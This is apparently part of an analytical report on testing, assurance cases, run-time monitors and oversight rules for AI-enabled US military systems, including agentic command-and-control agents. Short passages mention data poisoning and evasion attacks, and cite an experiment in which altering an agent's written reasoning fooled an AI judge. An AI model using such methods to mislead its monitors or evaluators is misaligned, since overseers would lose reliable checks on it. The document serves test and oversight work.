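Testers can still report failure rates under stated conditions. In the example, they can report 5% and 0.01% separately and leave out the average. Apart from sampling error, the simulated failure rate will lie between these figures whatever mix of the two tactics the enemy chooses. The higher figure is the one to plan with, though it does not cover a third tactic that nobody simulated.

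For weather, a single rate is more reasonable, as long as the testers keep the scenario and result of every run. They can then reweight the runs when the forecast changes instead of repeating them. If ice forms on 30% of missions in a winter campaign rather than 0.1%, the failure rate from icing rises from 0.001% to 0.3%. Reweighting works only for conditions that the original runs sampled well.

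Live results support narrower claims. From the 100 paired intercepts, the team could say that this version of the policy succeeds between about 80% and 90% of the time in conditions like those the team randomly sampled for the flights.

Simulated and live trials can support very different claims about rare failures. If the simulation gives a failure rate of one in 100,000, and the policy then completes 299 independent live flights in the same mix of conditions without a failure, the flights alone show with 95% confidence that the real rate is below 1%. An official who accepts the simulated rate is relying on the simulation for the claim that the real rate is 1,000 times lower than that limit.

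## Assurance cases, run-time monitors and retesting after updates

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as test results, simulation runs or mathematical proofs. It explains to officials why they can rely on a component's simulated failure rate, and what else must be true before a force can use the component. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends that engineers develop the case alongside the system, so that they can still change the design if they find a weak point in the argument.

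### An assurance case for the vehicle classifier

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for American defence programmes in which every system has the same top-level claim, which is roughly that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk for its whole life if people use it within a defined scope. In the first phase, developers define the scope, break the claim into parts, and decide what evidence each part needs and who will review it. In the second, they test and improve the system until its stakeholders accept the assurance case. The third phase consists of monitoring and reassessing the system for as long as it is in service.

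The framework lets developers choose the sub-claims. AMLAS, a University of York method that the Pentagon's guidebook lists among its best practices, is more specific about machine learning. Its argument covers, in order, the component's role in the larger system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

Suppose the vehicle classifier marks tanks for an analyst, who checks every alarm before anyone acts on it. Its scope is one valley, in daylight, at distances up to 2 kilometres, with or without snow. The table shows a small assurance case for this classifier. The last column lists "defeaters", the Department of Defense's term for reasons why a claim may be false despite the evidence.

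| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 85% of tanks is enough for the mission | Exercises with analysts | Analysts stop checking after weeks of correct alarms |
| The test pictures represent the valley | List of covered combinations, compared with recent drone pictures | Every tank has its turret facing forwards |
| The classifier finds at least 85% of tanks on bare ground | Measured pictures that the developers have never seen | Most pictures show the same few tanks |
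| The classifier finds at least 85% of tanks in snow | 2,000 synthetic pictures and 60 pairs of measured and synthetic ones | The rendering program draws snow wrongly |
| The drone runs the version that the testers examined | Version records and tests on the drone's computer | Compressing the network changed its outputs |

A real case would also need claims about false alarms and security.

The claim about snow assumes that the simulation is valid. Suppose the classifier finds the tank in 94% of the 2,000 synthetic pictures. In the 60 pairs, it finds the tank in 56 synthetic pictures and 52 measured ones. It succeeds only on the synthetic picture in six pairs and only on the measured one in two. Its detection rate is therefore about 7 percentage points higher on the synthetic pictures, and subtracting this difference from 94% gives a corrected estimate of about 87%.

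That is above the required 85%, but 60 pairs are too few to measure the correction precisely. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from about 78% to 96%, so the evidence does not support the claim. Without the assurance case, a reader might have seen only the 94%. To support the claim, the team would need more than 1,000 pairs, even if the estimate stayed the same. The team could instead remove snow from the scope or ask the commander whether finding 78% of tanks would be enough.

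The top-level claim of an assurance case can be less certain than any of its sub-claims, even when each is well supported. If the claim depends on five sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. The Department of Defense acknowledges that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess, especially when parts of the case rest on judgement.

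### Arguments for a decision already made

An assurance case can also rationalise a decision already made. The programme that wants to field the classifier usually writes the case. Its engineers start with the conclusion that the classifier is acceptable and look for evidence to support it, with little reason to look for evidence against it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them create only "the appearance of assurance".

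Under the process that Kapusta and colleagues propose, a determined programme could keep revising its argument until the reviewers gave in. Developers repeat the second phase until the stakeholders accept the assurance case, and the listed steps don't include abandoning the system. The framework also doesn't set a required level of performance or specify who should carry out the assessments.

Repeated testing makes an inadequate classifier more likely to pass at least once by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. An assurance case that cites only the successful tests will look convincing, so it should list every test, including those the classifier failed.

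The framework already provides part of the remedy by asking developers to define the claims, the types of evidence and the review procedure in the first phase. This helps if they also set the pass mark before they see any results. The Pentagon's guidebook tells them to document defeaters and answer them. But people are poor at finding faults in their own arguments, so it would be better to give this job to reviewers who are independent of the programme and whose task is to refute the case. They should be free to conclude that the classifier is unfit for service.

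### How a run-time monitor works

Some evidence in an assurance case may concern a run-time monitor instead of the learned component. A monitor is a simpler, separately checked function that watches the component while it runs and overrides unsafe actions. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to guide the system to a safe condition.

Suppose the flying policy must stay above 300 metres. Twenty times a second, the monitor receives the aircraft's altitude h and its rate of descent v. It first predicts what will happen if the policy's next command goes through and a simple backup controller then pulls the aircraft up. The aircraft keeps descending for a short delay τ before the backup takes effect, and then loses more height while it levels out. If the backup can produce a steady upward acceleration a, the total loss of height is

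vτ + v²/(2a)

The monitor then tests the prediction against the limit:

h − vτ − v²/(2a) ≥ 300

With a descent of 150 metres per second, a delay of half a second and an upward acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, the aircraft will lose 75 + 375 = 450 metres before it stops descending. Above 750 metres, the monitor leaves the policy in control. At 750 metres, the monitor switches to the backup, which levels the wings and climbs. The monitor should return control to the policy only once the aircraft is comfortably above 750 metres. Otherwise, the two controllers may take over from each other several times a second.

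This calculation is short enough to check by hand, but it can still be wrong. If the aircraft is actually descending at 160 metres per second, it will level out at about 243 metres. If heavy weapons under the wings reduce the acceleration to 20 metres per second squared, it will level out at about 113 metres. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a large margin makes the monitor interrupt safe manoeuvres.

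Collisions are harder to predict because the other aircraft may turn. An opponent that can accelerate sideways at 60 metres per second squared can move 120 metres from its predicted path in two seconds. To guarantee a separation of 150 metres, the monitor would have to break off whenever it predicted a pass closer than 270 metres, even though most opponents would not make the sharpest possible turn.

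### How far a monitor reduces the evidence needed

The Department of Defense says that certification requires weaker evidence when a system has a validated monitor. The arithmetic supports this for the altitude limit. Suppose the air force requires that the aircraft hit the ground in fewer than one in 100,000 missions. Showing this by testing the policy alone would take about 300,000 missions without a crash. With a monitor, the aircraft crashes only if the policy gives a dangerous command and the monitor fails to prevent the crash. If the policy gives a dangerous command in fewer than 1% of missions, and the monitor fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of those cases, the overall crash rate is below one in 100,000.

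Under the failure-free formula, testers can support these two figures with 299 trials of the policy and 2,995 of the monitor, although confidence in the combined result may be as low as 90%. They can run many of the monitor's trials in simulation by starting the aircraft in dangerous dives, provided the flight model is valid and the dives resemble those the policy actually gets into.

The saving disappears if one fault can disable both protections. Suppose that in one mission in 10,000, a faulty altimeter gives both the policy and the monitor the wrong altitude and the aircraft crashes. The total crash rate rises to about 11 in 100,000, even if both perform well with a working altimeter. Testers therefore have to look for sensors, power supplies and software that the two share.

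A monitor also provides no evidence that the policy performs its task well. If the monitor has to pull the aircraft out of every attack, the aircraft will stay safe but never complete one. The assurance case should therefore include the number of interventions per mission.

The argument for run-time monitors is much weaker in target identification. According to the department, monitors also guard against violations of the rules of engagement, the orders that determine when and against whom troops may use force. Some of these rules are easy to check, such as a ban on releasing weapons outside a certain area. But to stop an attack on a bus that the classifier has labelled a tank, the monitor would have to identify the bus correctly, and engineers use a classifier largely because they have no simple rule for doing that.

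Simple limits can still prevent some wrong identifications. In the valley with 10,000 vehicles, the classifier raised 590 alarms, of which 95 were correct. Suppose 40% of the civilian vehicles are in a village with no tanks, and the monitor blocks all alarms there. False alarms fall from 495 to 297, but still only about one in four of the remaining alarms is correct.

A second classifier might do better. If it also gets 95% of each group right and its errors are independent, about 90 correct alarms and 25 false ones remain. But two classifiers trained on the same synthetic pictures will probably make many of the same mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 248 remain, and only 27% of alarms are correct. The second classifier is also a learned component, so it needs its own assurance case. The guidebook also allows monitors that use machine learning to detect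 unusual behaviour, and each of those needs one too.

There may also be no safe action for a run-time monitor to switch to. Climbing is almost always acceptable for an aircraft that is too low. Holding fire protects a bus that has been mistaken for a target, but if a ship's defences hold fire because an identification is doubtful, they may let a missile through.

The department's claim is therefore sound for limits that engineers can express in reliably measured quantities, as long as they have a tested backup. The department concedes that defining a safety boundary in many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge, and that the monitor needs its own verification and validation. For target identification, a monitor only slightly reduces the evidence needed for the classifier.

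### Which evidence survives a change

An assurance case applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. Under the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, developers reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and after the discovery of an unanticipated risk. The framework treats retraining as a modification to be managed. Developers do not need to start the assurance case again each time, because different changes affect different parts of the evidence.

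| Change | Evidence that mostly survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Requirements, and measured test pictures that the developers have not seen | All results of the old classifier, including its results on paired pictures |
| New camera | Requirements and the list of conditions | Test pictures, the validation of the camera simulation, and the classifier's results |
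| New enemy camouflage | Results for vehicles without the camouflage | List of conditions, vehicle models, and results against the camouflage |

Retraining the policy invalidates less of the evidence for the altitude monitor than of the evidence for the policy itself, because the monitor's formula doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its commands. But testers should check whether the new policy gets into steeper dives than the old one. Making the aircraft heavier has the opposite effect, because the monitor's acceleration figure becomes wrong while the policy stays the same.

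A new mission can also invalidate evidence even if the system hasn't changed. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and was meant for a low-intensity conflict, but has to fly where an enemy blocks the signal. Its earlier test flights, however good, did not cover the new mission.

To limit retesting, the department recommends isolating safety-critical code from the rest. Engineers can then change the colours on an operator's map without repeating the flight tests. Isolation works less well for learned components, because a retrained classifier can affect everything that uses its labels, even if its code is well separated from the flight controls.

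### Regression tests and hidden failures

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. When the test is automated, a program runs each new model on a stored collection of pictures and scenarios, compares its results with the old model's case by case, and blocks the release if results on important cases have become worse. The collection should include every failure that testers or users have found.

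Comparing only the average score can hide new failures. Suppose developers retrain the vehicle classifier and test both versions on the same 1,000 pictures:

| Pictures | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bare ground, daylight (600) | 570 (95%) | 594 (99%) |
| Snow, daylight (340) | 323 (95%) | 329 (97%) |
| Snow, dusk (60) | 57 (95%) | 27 (45%) |
| All (1,000) | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |

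The new version corrects 30 errors in the easier conditions and adds 30 at dusk. A unit that operates mostly at dusk would be much worse off, although the average is the same. The program can find such a change only if someone has labelled the pictures by time of day, or if an engineer looks at the new failures and notices what they have in common.

Chance events can make an unchanged policy seem to have become worse. If a policy succeeds in 95% of runs in each of 500 scenarios, and testers run every scenario twice with different random seeds, the first run will succeed and the second fail in about 24 scenarios on average. Using the same seeds helps only until the new policy takes a different action, after which the two runs diverge. Testers therefore need to compare success rates over many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 85% in one scenario, they need about 140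 runs of each version. They can easily do that many in simulation, but rarely in flight.

The stored tests also become less useful over time. If developers study the failures and retrain the classifier to correct them, they gradually fit it to the test collection. It makes sense to keep part of the collection away from the developers and add new pictures from operations.

### Detecting drift in service

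Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance. A program can detect changes in the inputs without the correct answers, for example by comparing the brightness of this month's pictures with that of the test pictures. It will probably detect the first snowfall, but it may raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect the classifier, and it may miss a small patch of camouflage netting that causes the classifier to fail.

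To measure performance, people have to check some of the classifier's answers. Suppose analysts review 100 alarms from a new site every week, and normally find ten errors, with a standard deviation of three. A limit of three standard deviations would raise an alarm only at 19 errors, so it would usually miss a lasting increase to 16. A cumulative sum is more sensitive. If xₜ is the number of errors in week t, the analysts calculate

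Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 13)

and investigate when S reaches 12. With ten errors a week, S usually stays near zero. With 16 a week, it grows by three each week and reaches 12 in the fourth.

Missed tanks are much harder to detect this way. In the valley example, the classifier leaves 9,410 vehicles unmarked, and only five of them are tanks. Analysts who check 100 unmarked vehicles at random have about a 5% chance of finding one. If the number of missed tanks doubles, the chance rises to only about 10%. The analysts would learn more by comparing the classifier's output with independent reports of where tanks were.

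A few systems keep learning in service, so their behavior can drift even when their surroundings stay the same. In a hypothetical example from the Department of Defense, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. This could affect how it drives over any brown terrain, and testers might barely notice the change. Such systems may also forget how to handle rare situations because they spend most of their time in ordinary ones.

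The department expects autonomous systems to need testing after acceptance, since many serious failures are too rare to appear earlier. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. A red team can test the system against new camouflage before an enemy uses it, which passive monitoring cannot do.

### Agentic systems in command and control

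Changes are harder to detect in agentic AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own information sources and software tools, remember earlier work, and may delegate tasks to other agents. According to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026, a capability in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

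Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in agentic systems. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices depend on eight assumptions, all of which agentic systems weaken. The assumptions fall into four groups: that testers can specify the system's behaviour in advance, that this behaviour stays stable, that results for one component still hold after integration, and that a human operator can supervise the whole system.

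One of their scenarios shows how test evidence can become outdated without a software update. An agent maintains a picture of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own inferences, which the next officer cannot distinguish from observations. These memories influence the agent's later behavior, but they did not exist when it was tested. The software version is the same, so nothing triggers a retest. Erasing the memory would restore the tested condition but remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

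In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid by itself, but the plans assume different timelines and positions for the same forces. The fault appears only when the coordinating agent combines the plans, so testing the agents separately would not reveal it.

Small errors also accumulate over long tasks, because each output becomes the next input. Testers therefore need to repeat whole tasks and examine the steps as well as the final answer.

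Richard and colleagues conclude that documented methods do not justify broad claims about how an agentic system will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims once the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent is fit for a specific role under stated conditions, and that software blocks certain actions before the agent carries them out. They might also show that they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the agent's final answer looks acceptable, and that they have measured how much results vary between runs.

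Blocking an action works like a run-time monitor and has the same limits. Software can require authorisation before an agent reassigns any unit, but it cannot easily determine whether a reassignment fits the commander's intent. Testers can use another AI model to judge long tasks. However, Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider such judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certification.

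They based their conclusions on a comparison of documents with the properties of agentic systems and did no experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also left human supervision for later research, although a commander's approval is often the main safeguard against a bad recommendation. Approval provides little protection if staff approve almost everything.

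Richard and colleagues propose handling the uncertainty that testing can't remove by setting conditions under which the evidence expires and assigning responsibility for what remains unknown. Fielding a system then becomes a continuing decision. For example, approval for a planning agent might lapse after 90 days, when somebody connects a new data source, or when the agent's results vary more between runs than they did in testing. A named officer would then have to renew the approval based on new tests or withdraw the agent.

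Setting an expiry date for test evidence seems more honest than treating an old report as permanently valid, but it doesn't settle how long the evidence should last. Ninety days may be too long for an agent that remembers every conversation, and needlessly short for one whose memory is reset each morning. A programme could start with short periods and extend them if repeated tests give stable results. The officer would also need the authority to withdraw an agent that staff had come to depend on, and a tested way of working without it.

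## Official rules and the capacity to test

An expiry date on an approval helps only if somebody has the authority, staff and data to test the system again. The main US rules are in DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons.

### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset by their purpose and by who may see them. It uses the term "validation dataset" for data used in tuning.

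| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjust the component's parameters | Yes |
| Validation (tuning data) | Monitor learning and choose settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the trained component can and cannot do | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Judge performance in operational use | No |

The independent test set may not share any items with the other three sets. It has to represent the conditions of use, and testers build it by drawing on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. It should contain familiar and unfamiliar examples and allow for faulty inputs. For the vehicle classifier, it might include pictures of tanks like those in the training set, pictures of a type missing from the developers' data, and a few pictures taken through a dirty lens. The testers keep this set in reserve and enlarge it over time.

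The ban on shared items still allows closely related pictures in both sets. Suppose a drone takes 20 pictures on each of 100 flights, and testers pick 200 of the 2,000 pictures at random for the independent set. No picture is in both sets, but about 88 of the 100 flights (1 − 0.9²⁰) will have pictures in both. The classifier will then be tested on many of the same tanks, in the same light, that it saw in training. Reserving whole flights, or preferably whole locations, for the independent set avoids this.

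The independent set may include synthetic data, as long as the test plan states which data are real and which are synthetic. New pictures from the developers' own generator would satisfy the ban on shared items, but they would have the same flaws as the training pictures.

Testers also need the developers' data to tell whether an example is unfamiliar to the component. Under the manual, the programme manager is responsible for giving them the training data and the component's technical specifications. Test organisations are also to help draft the contract so that it covers access to trained parameters, training methods and interface documents.

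### When the test data are adequate

Testers have to define in advance what makes a test adequate. The manual gives two examples of suitable measures. One is the diversity of the test data, meaning how much they differ from the training data. The other is whether the test data contain the combinations of features that occur in operations. This second measure is close to the combinatorial comparison of datasets that Lanus and Freeman describe.

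The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Adding 500 pictures of tanks in a jungle would make the classifier's test data more diverse but would add no evidence about a snowy valley. If recent pictures from the valley contain 400 pairs of conditions and the test data contain 380 of them, 5% are missing whether or not the jungle pictures are included.

The manual sets no pass mark for either measure. A single number would be hard to justify, because a classifier whose alarms an analyst checks needs less evidence than one that guides a missile. But without a pass mark, a programme can pick the measure on which its data look best, so reviewers should see the results for both.

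### Simulation for rare and dangerous conditions

Every test strategy under the manual must include simulation and a plan for checking it. The department wants simulation to support tests of individual models, the integrated system and the human-machine team, and to cover rare and dangerous conditions. Testers must connect the live system to virtual and constructive simulations to safely explore how it fails and how it performs when damaged. For instance, they could show the classifier's analyst a simulated camera failure while friendly troops are in the image.

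These simulations go through the usual accreditation. The manual adds that the checks should focus on how faithfully the simulation represents the system's performance and its surroundings, and that testers must record the versions of its hardware and software. A programme can follow every step and still lack live data for conditions such as a camera failure. It may then have to tell the approving official that nobody has checked the simulated failure against a real one.

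The department also requires tests against deliberate attacks on the learned component. These include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used for training or testing, and evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the component's inputs. Testers can add poisoned images to a copy of the training set and measure the damage, but they have to guess how many an attacker could insert undetected.

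### Learned policies outside the manual

The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI. It therefore does not cover the policies that flew the X-62A or most of the planning agents that Richard and colleagues studied. These systems remain subject to the department's general rules for operational testing, but the rules on datasets were not written for them. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded types mature.

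The exclusion accurately reflects the state of the methods, and some of the rules would be hard to apply anyway. A policy has no fixed training set, since it produces its own experience by flying. The nearest equivalent to an independent test set would be a reserved set of scenarios, opponents and simulators that the developers have never used. If developers know which opponents the testers will use, they can train the policy against them, and its success in the test will reveal little about how it would perform against others.

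More general methods may be coming. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials review the methods before any publication, and parts may be classified, so outsiders might never learn whether they cover reinforcement learning. The order also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

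### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An autonomous weapon, under the directive, is one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once somebody has activated it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires rigorous verification and validation of such weapons and realistic developmental and operational tests. The same requirement covers semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets. Together with training and doctrine, the tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will

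- work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take practicable countermeasures
- finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator
- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The policy does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically. A programme could therefore decide that it is sufficient to show that a weapon attacks the wrong target in fewer than one engagement in 100, or in fewer than one in 1,000, although the second takes about ten times as many failure-free trials.

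The requirement about adversaries is the hardest to meet by testing, because an enemy can pick the tactic that works best and an average failure rate doesn't account for that. To meet the directive, testers have to look for the most damaging tactic an enemy could realistically use.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed missile or drone attacks. Exempt weapons must still pass tests. The flying policy would need the senior approvals if it selected and fired on targets without human authorization. The vehicle classifier would not need them if an analyst selected every target. The directive does not cover unarmed drones.

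A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Retraining is a difficult case because it can change behaviour without changing the code, as when the retrained classifier improved in daylight but failed at dusk. The services must test any changes made after initial operational testing, so regression results could show whether the new behaviour is still within the approval.

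### The overdue revision

Trump's order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version by early December, though it may have issued one quietly. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revised doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

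One dispute about the revision is over what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the definition should include software that selects targets and directs drones, even if each drone only follows orders. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

The wider definition would give testers much more to do. They would have to test the commanding software with every type of drone and sensor that feeds it, and with old data, instead of testing each drone and then approving the whole force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran that the military's records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were outdated. Even a perfect image classifier might not have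 prevented the strike, because the error was reportedly in the records. This is a good reason to test the whole targeting process, however the directive defines it.

A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text is less strict. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without further intervention. This matters to testers because they can count on a person to catch some of the component's errors only if that person checks each attack.

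Some senators want to put part of the directive into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved the bill's AI rules. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

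A law would also be harder to set aside. In 2026 the Pentagon created a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. The manual and the directive are largely departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive parts of them, although American law separately requires operational testing of major weapons.

### Who checks the tests

The rules assign much of the work to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. Under the directive, it sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in 2025, while the number of learned components was growing.

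The Pentagon's chief AI office is supposed to issue guidance on testing AI, but its Responsible AI Division is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarises a report that GAO, the congressional audit office, published on 14 October. Only three of the division's ten posts were filled in February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division does not run weapons tests, so these figures do not show how many tests went undone, but they suggest that test teams had few people to ask for help.

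GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system after fielding. Finding risks is reassuring, if anything, because a team that has looked for them should find some. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because retesting depends on somebody noticing that a component has changed. But ten projects are a small sample, and even if GAO had picked them at random, the share of all projects with this uncertainty could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, when a monitoring plan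 may not exist yet.

### Money and the planned command

Spending plans have grown much faster than the test offices. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025 to speed up drone adoption, started with $225 million. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it, according to CSIS, or about 240 times as much. If the group spent 1% of that on testing, it would spend $540 million, more than twice its first budget. Even with that money, it would need to find experienced testers, which is harder to do quickly than buying drones.

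Congress may not provide the full amount. Defense Daily published *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* in December alongside a report that Trump was still pressing for his full $1.5 trillion defence request. Reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold, no longer seemed viable.

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports the schedule from a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander to Trump by 7 January. The command should reach a first operational capability by 1 October 2027.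 If Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Defense Daily describes support for the command in the annual defence bill as tenuous.

For learned components, much depends on who does the testing. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, developmental testing falls to an office for unmanned systems that reports directly to senior leaders. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, covered the office's creation in July. A joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate's bill would create a similar command with authority over operational tests.

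One advantage of combining these functions is that testers could reproduce a failure in simulation the same day operators reported it. But an organisation responsible for deploying drones quickly would also judge whether they are ready. The services already face this conflict of interest because they run their own operational test agencies, and they usually guard against it by not having testers answer to programme managers. The published plans do not make clear whether the task force's testers would have that independence, or how DOT&E would oversee them.

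### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth's clearest instructions on speed concern counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 in which he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If another part of the government has tested the same configuration for the same use, officials must use those results. They must also grant interim or restricted approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

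A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose a new counter-drone gun would prevent one casualty a week at a base, and another round of tests would take eight weeks. The gun has a probability q of a serious fault that the tests would find, and the fault would cause L casualties if the gun went into service with it. Testing first saves lives on average if

qL > 8

If the fault might bring down a friendly transport aircraft with 100 people on board, testing first is better at q = 0.10 but worse at q = 0.05. The argument is hard to settle because nobody knows q that precisely before the tests. A restriction can make it easier to settle. For example, if the crew switches the gun off whenever a friendly aircraft is near, and this reduces L to 20, fielding the gun at once is better even at q = 0.10. Interim approvals are therefore sensible when the restriction is simple and crews will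 obey it.

Reusing earlier results is also reasonable for properties that stay the same from base to base, such as whether the gun's radio interferes with other equipment. For a learned component, officials should first compare the earlier test conditions with those at the new base. A detector that passed its tests over a desert has not been tested against drones in front of snow-covered trees, even if the threat and the software are the same.

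CSIS wants the armed forces to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Its evidence comes mostly from Ukraine. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew as soldiers asked for new functions.

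This is good evidence that users in combat can improve software quickly, but weaker evidence about learned components that choose targets. A soldier notices when a map shows his own unit in the wrong place, but may never find out that a drone attacked the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines. CSIS also says Russia already fields fully autonomous systems, but elsewhere concedes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a single platform. Most of the combat experience it cites comes from drones with human pilots.

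Combat tests a system against a real enemy, which no test range can do, but the records may be incomplete. Suppose a force launches 1,000 autonomous drones. Video from 700 of them shows that 35, or 5%, attacked the wrong target, and the force loses contact with the other 300 before the end of their flights. The true share for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3.5%, if none of the 300 attacked the wrong target, to 33.5%, if all of them did. Jamming may have caused both the lost contact and the wrong attacks, so it would be risky to assume that the missing drones did as well as the others.

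### The case for more testing

Analysts who want more testing generally do not ask for longer delays. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington research centre, recommends common, validated simulation tools that contractors and testers can share, including models of the enemy. It also recommends involving testers and operators from early in a programme, when faults are cheapest to fix, and using contracts that identify which parts of a system use AI. Without that information, testers may overlook "hidden AI", such as a learned component inside a sensor they assumed to be conventional.

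Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. On this view, testing helps a force fight because operators learn from it when to rely on a system. Some commanders seem to agree. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining targets, but only if people are confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend".

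The evidence that the military is fielding learned components faster than it evaluates them consists mainly of unfilled posts, late guidance and uncertain monitoring. These are warning signs, but they do not show how often fielded components fail or whether more testing would have prevented the failures. Advocates of faster fielding likewise have not shown publicly how many lives or battles have been lost because of formal testing. Both sides would benefit from failure records like those the Senate bill would require.

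The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because CSIS also wants systematic performance evaluation and analysis after each mission. Exercises can provide proper test data if the team keeps the software version fixed, predicts the results and records every failure. CNAS points out that test safety rules could be relaxed for uncrewed systems because fewer lives are at risk. That would allow flights that were impossible with a pilot on board the X-62A.

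Cheap drones also make it affordable to test modest reliability claims. If a drone costs $2,000 and a team flies 30 independent trials a day, the 299 failure-free trials needed to support a 1% failure rate take only ten days and cost about $600,000 in drones, even if every drone is lost. Supporting a rate of 0.1% would take about 100 days, during which a programme that retrained the component every month would have retrained it three times.
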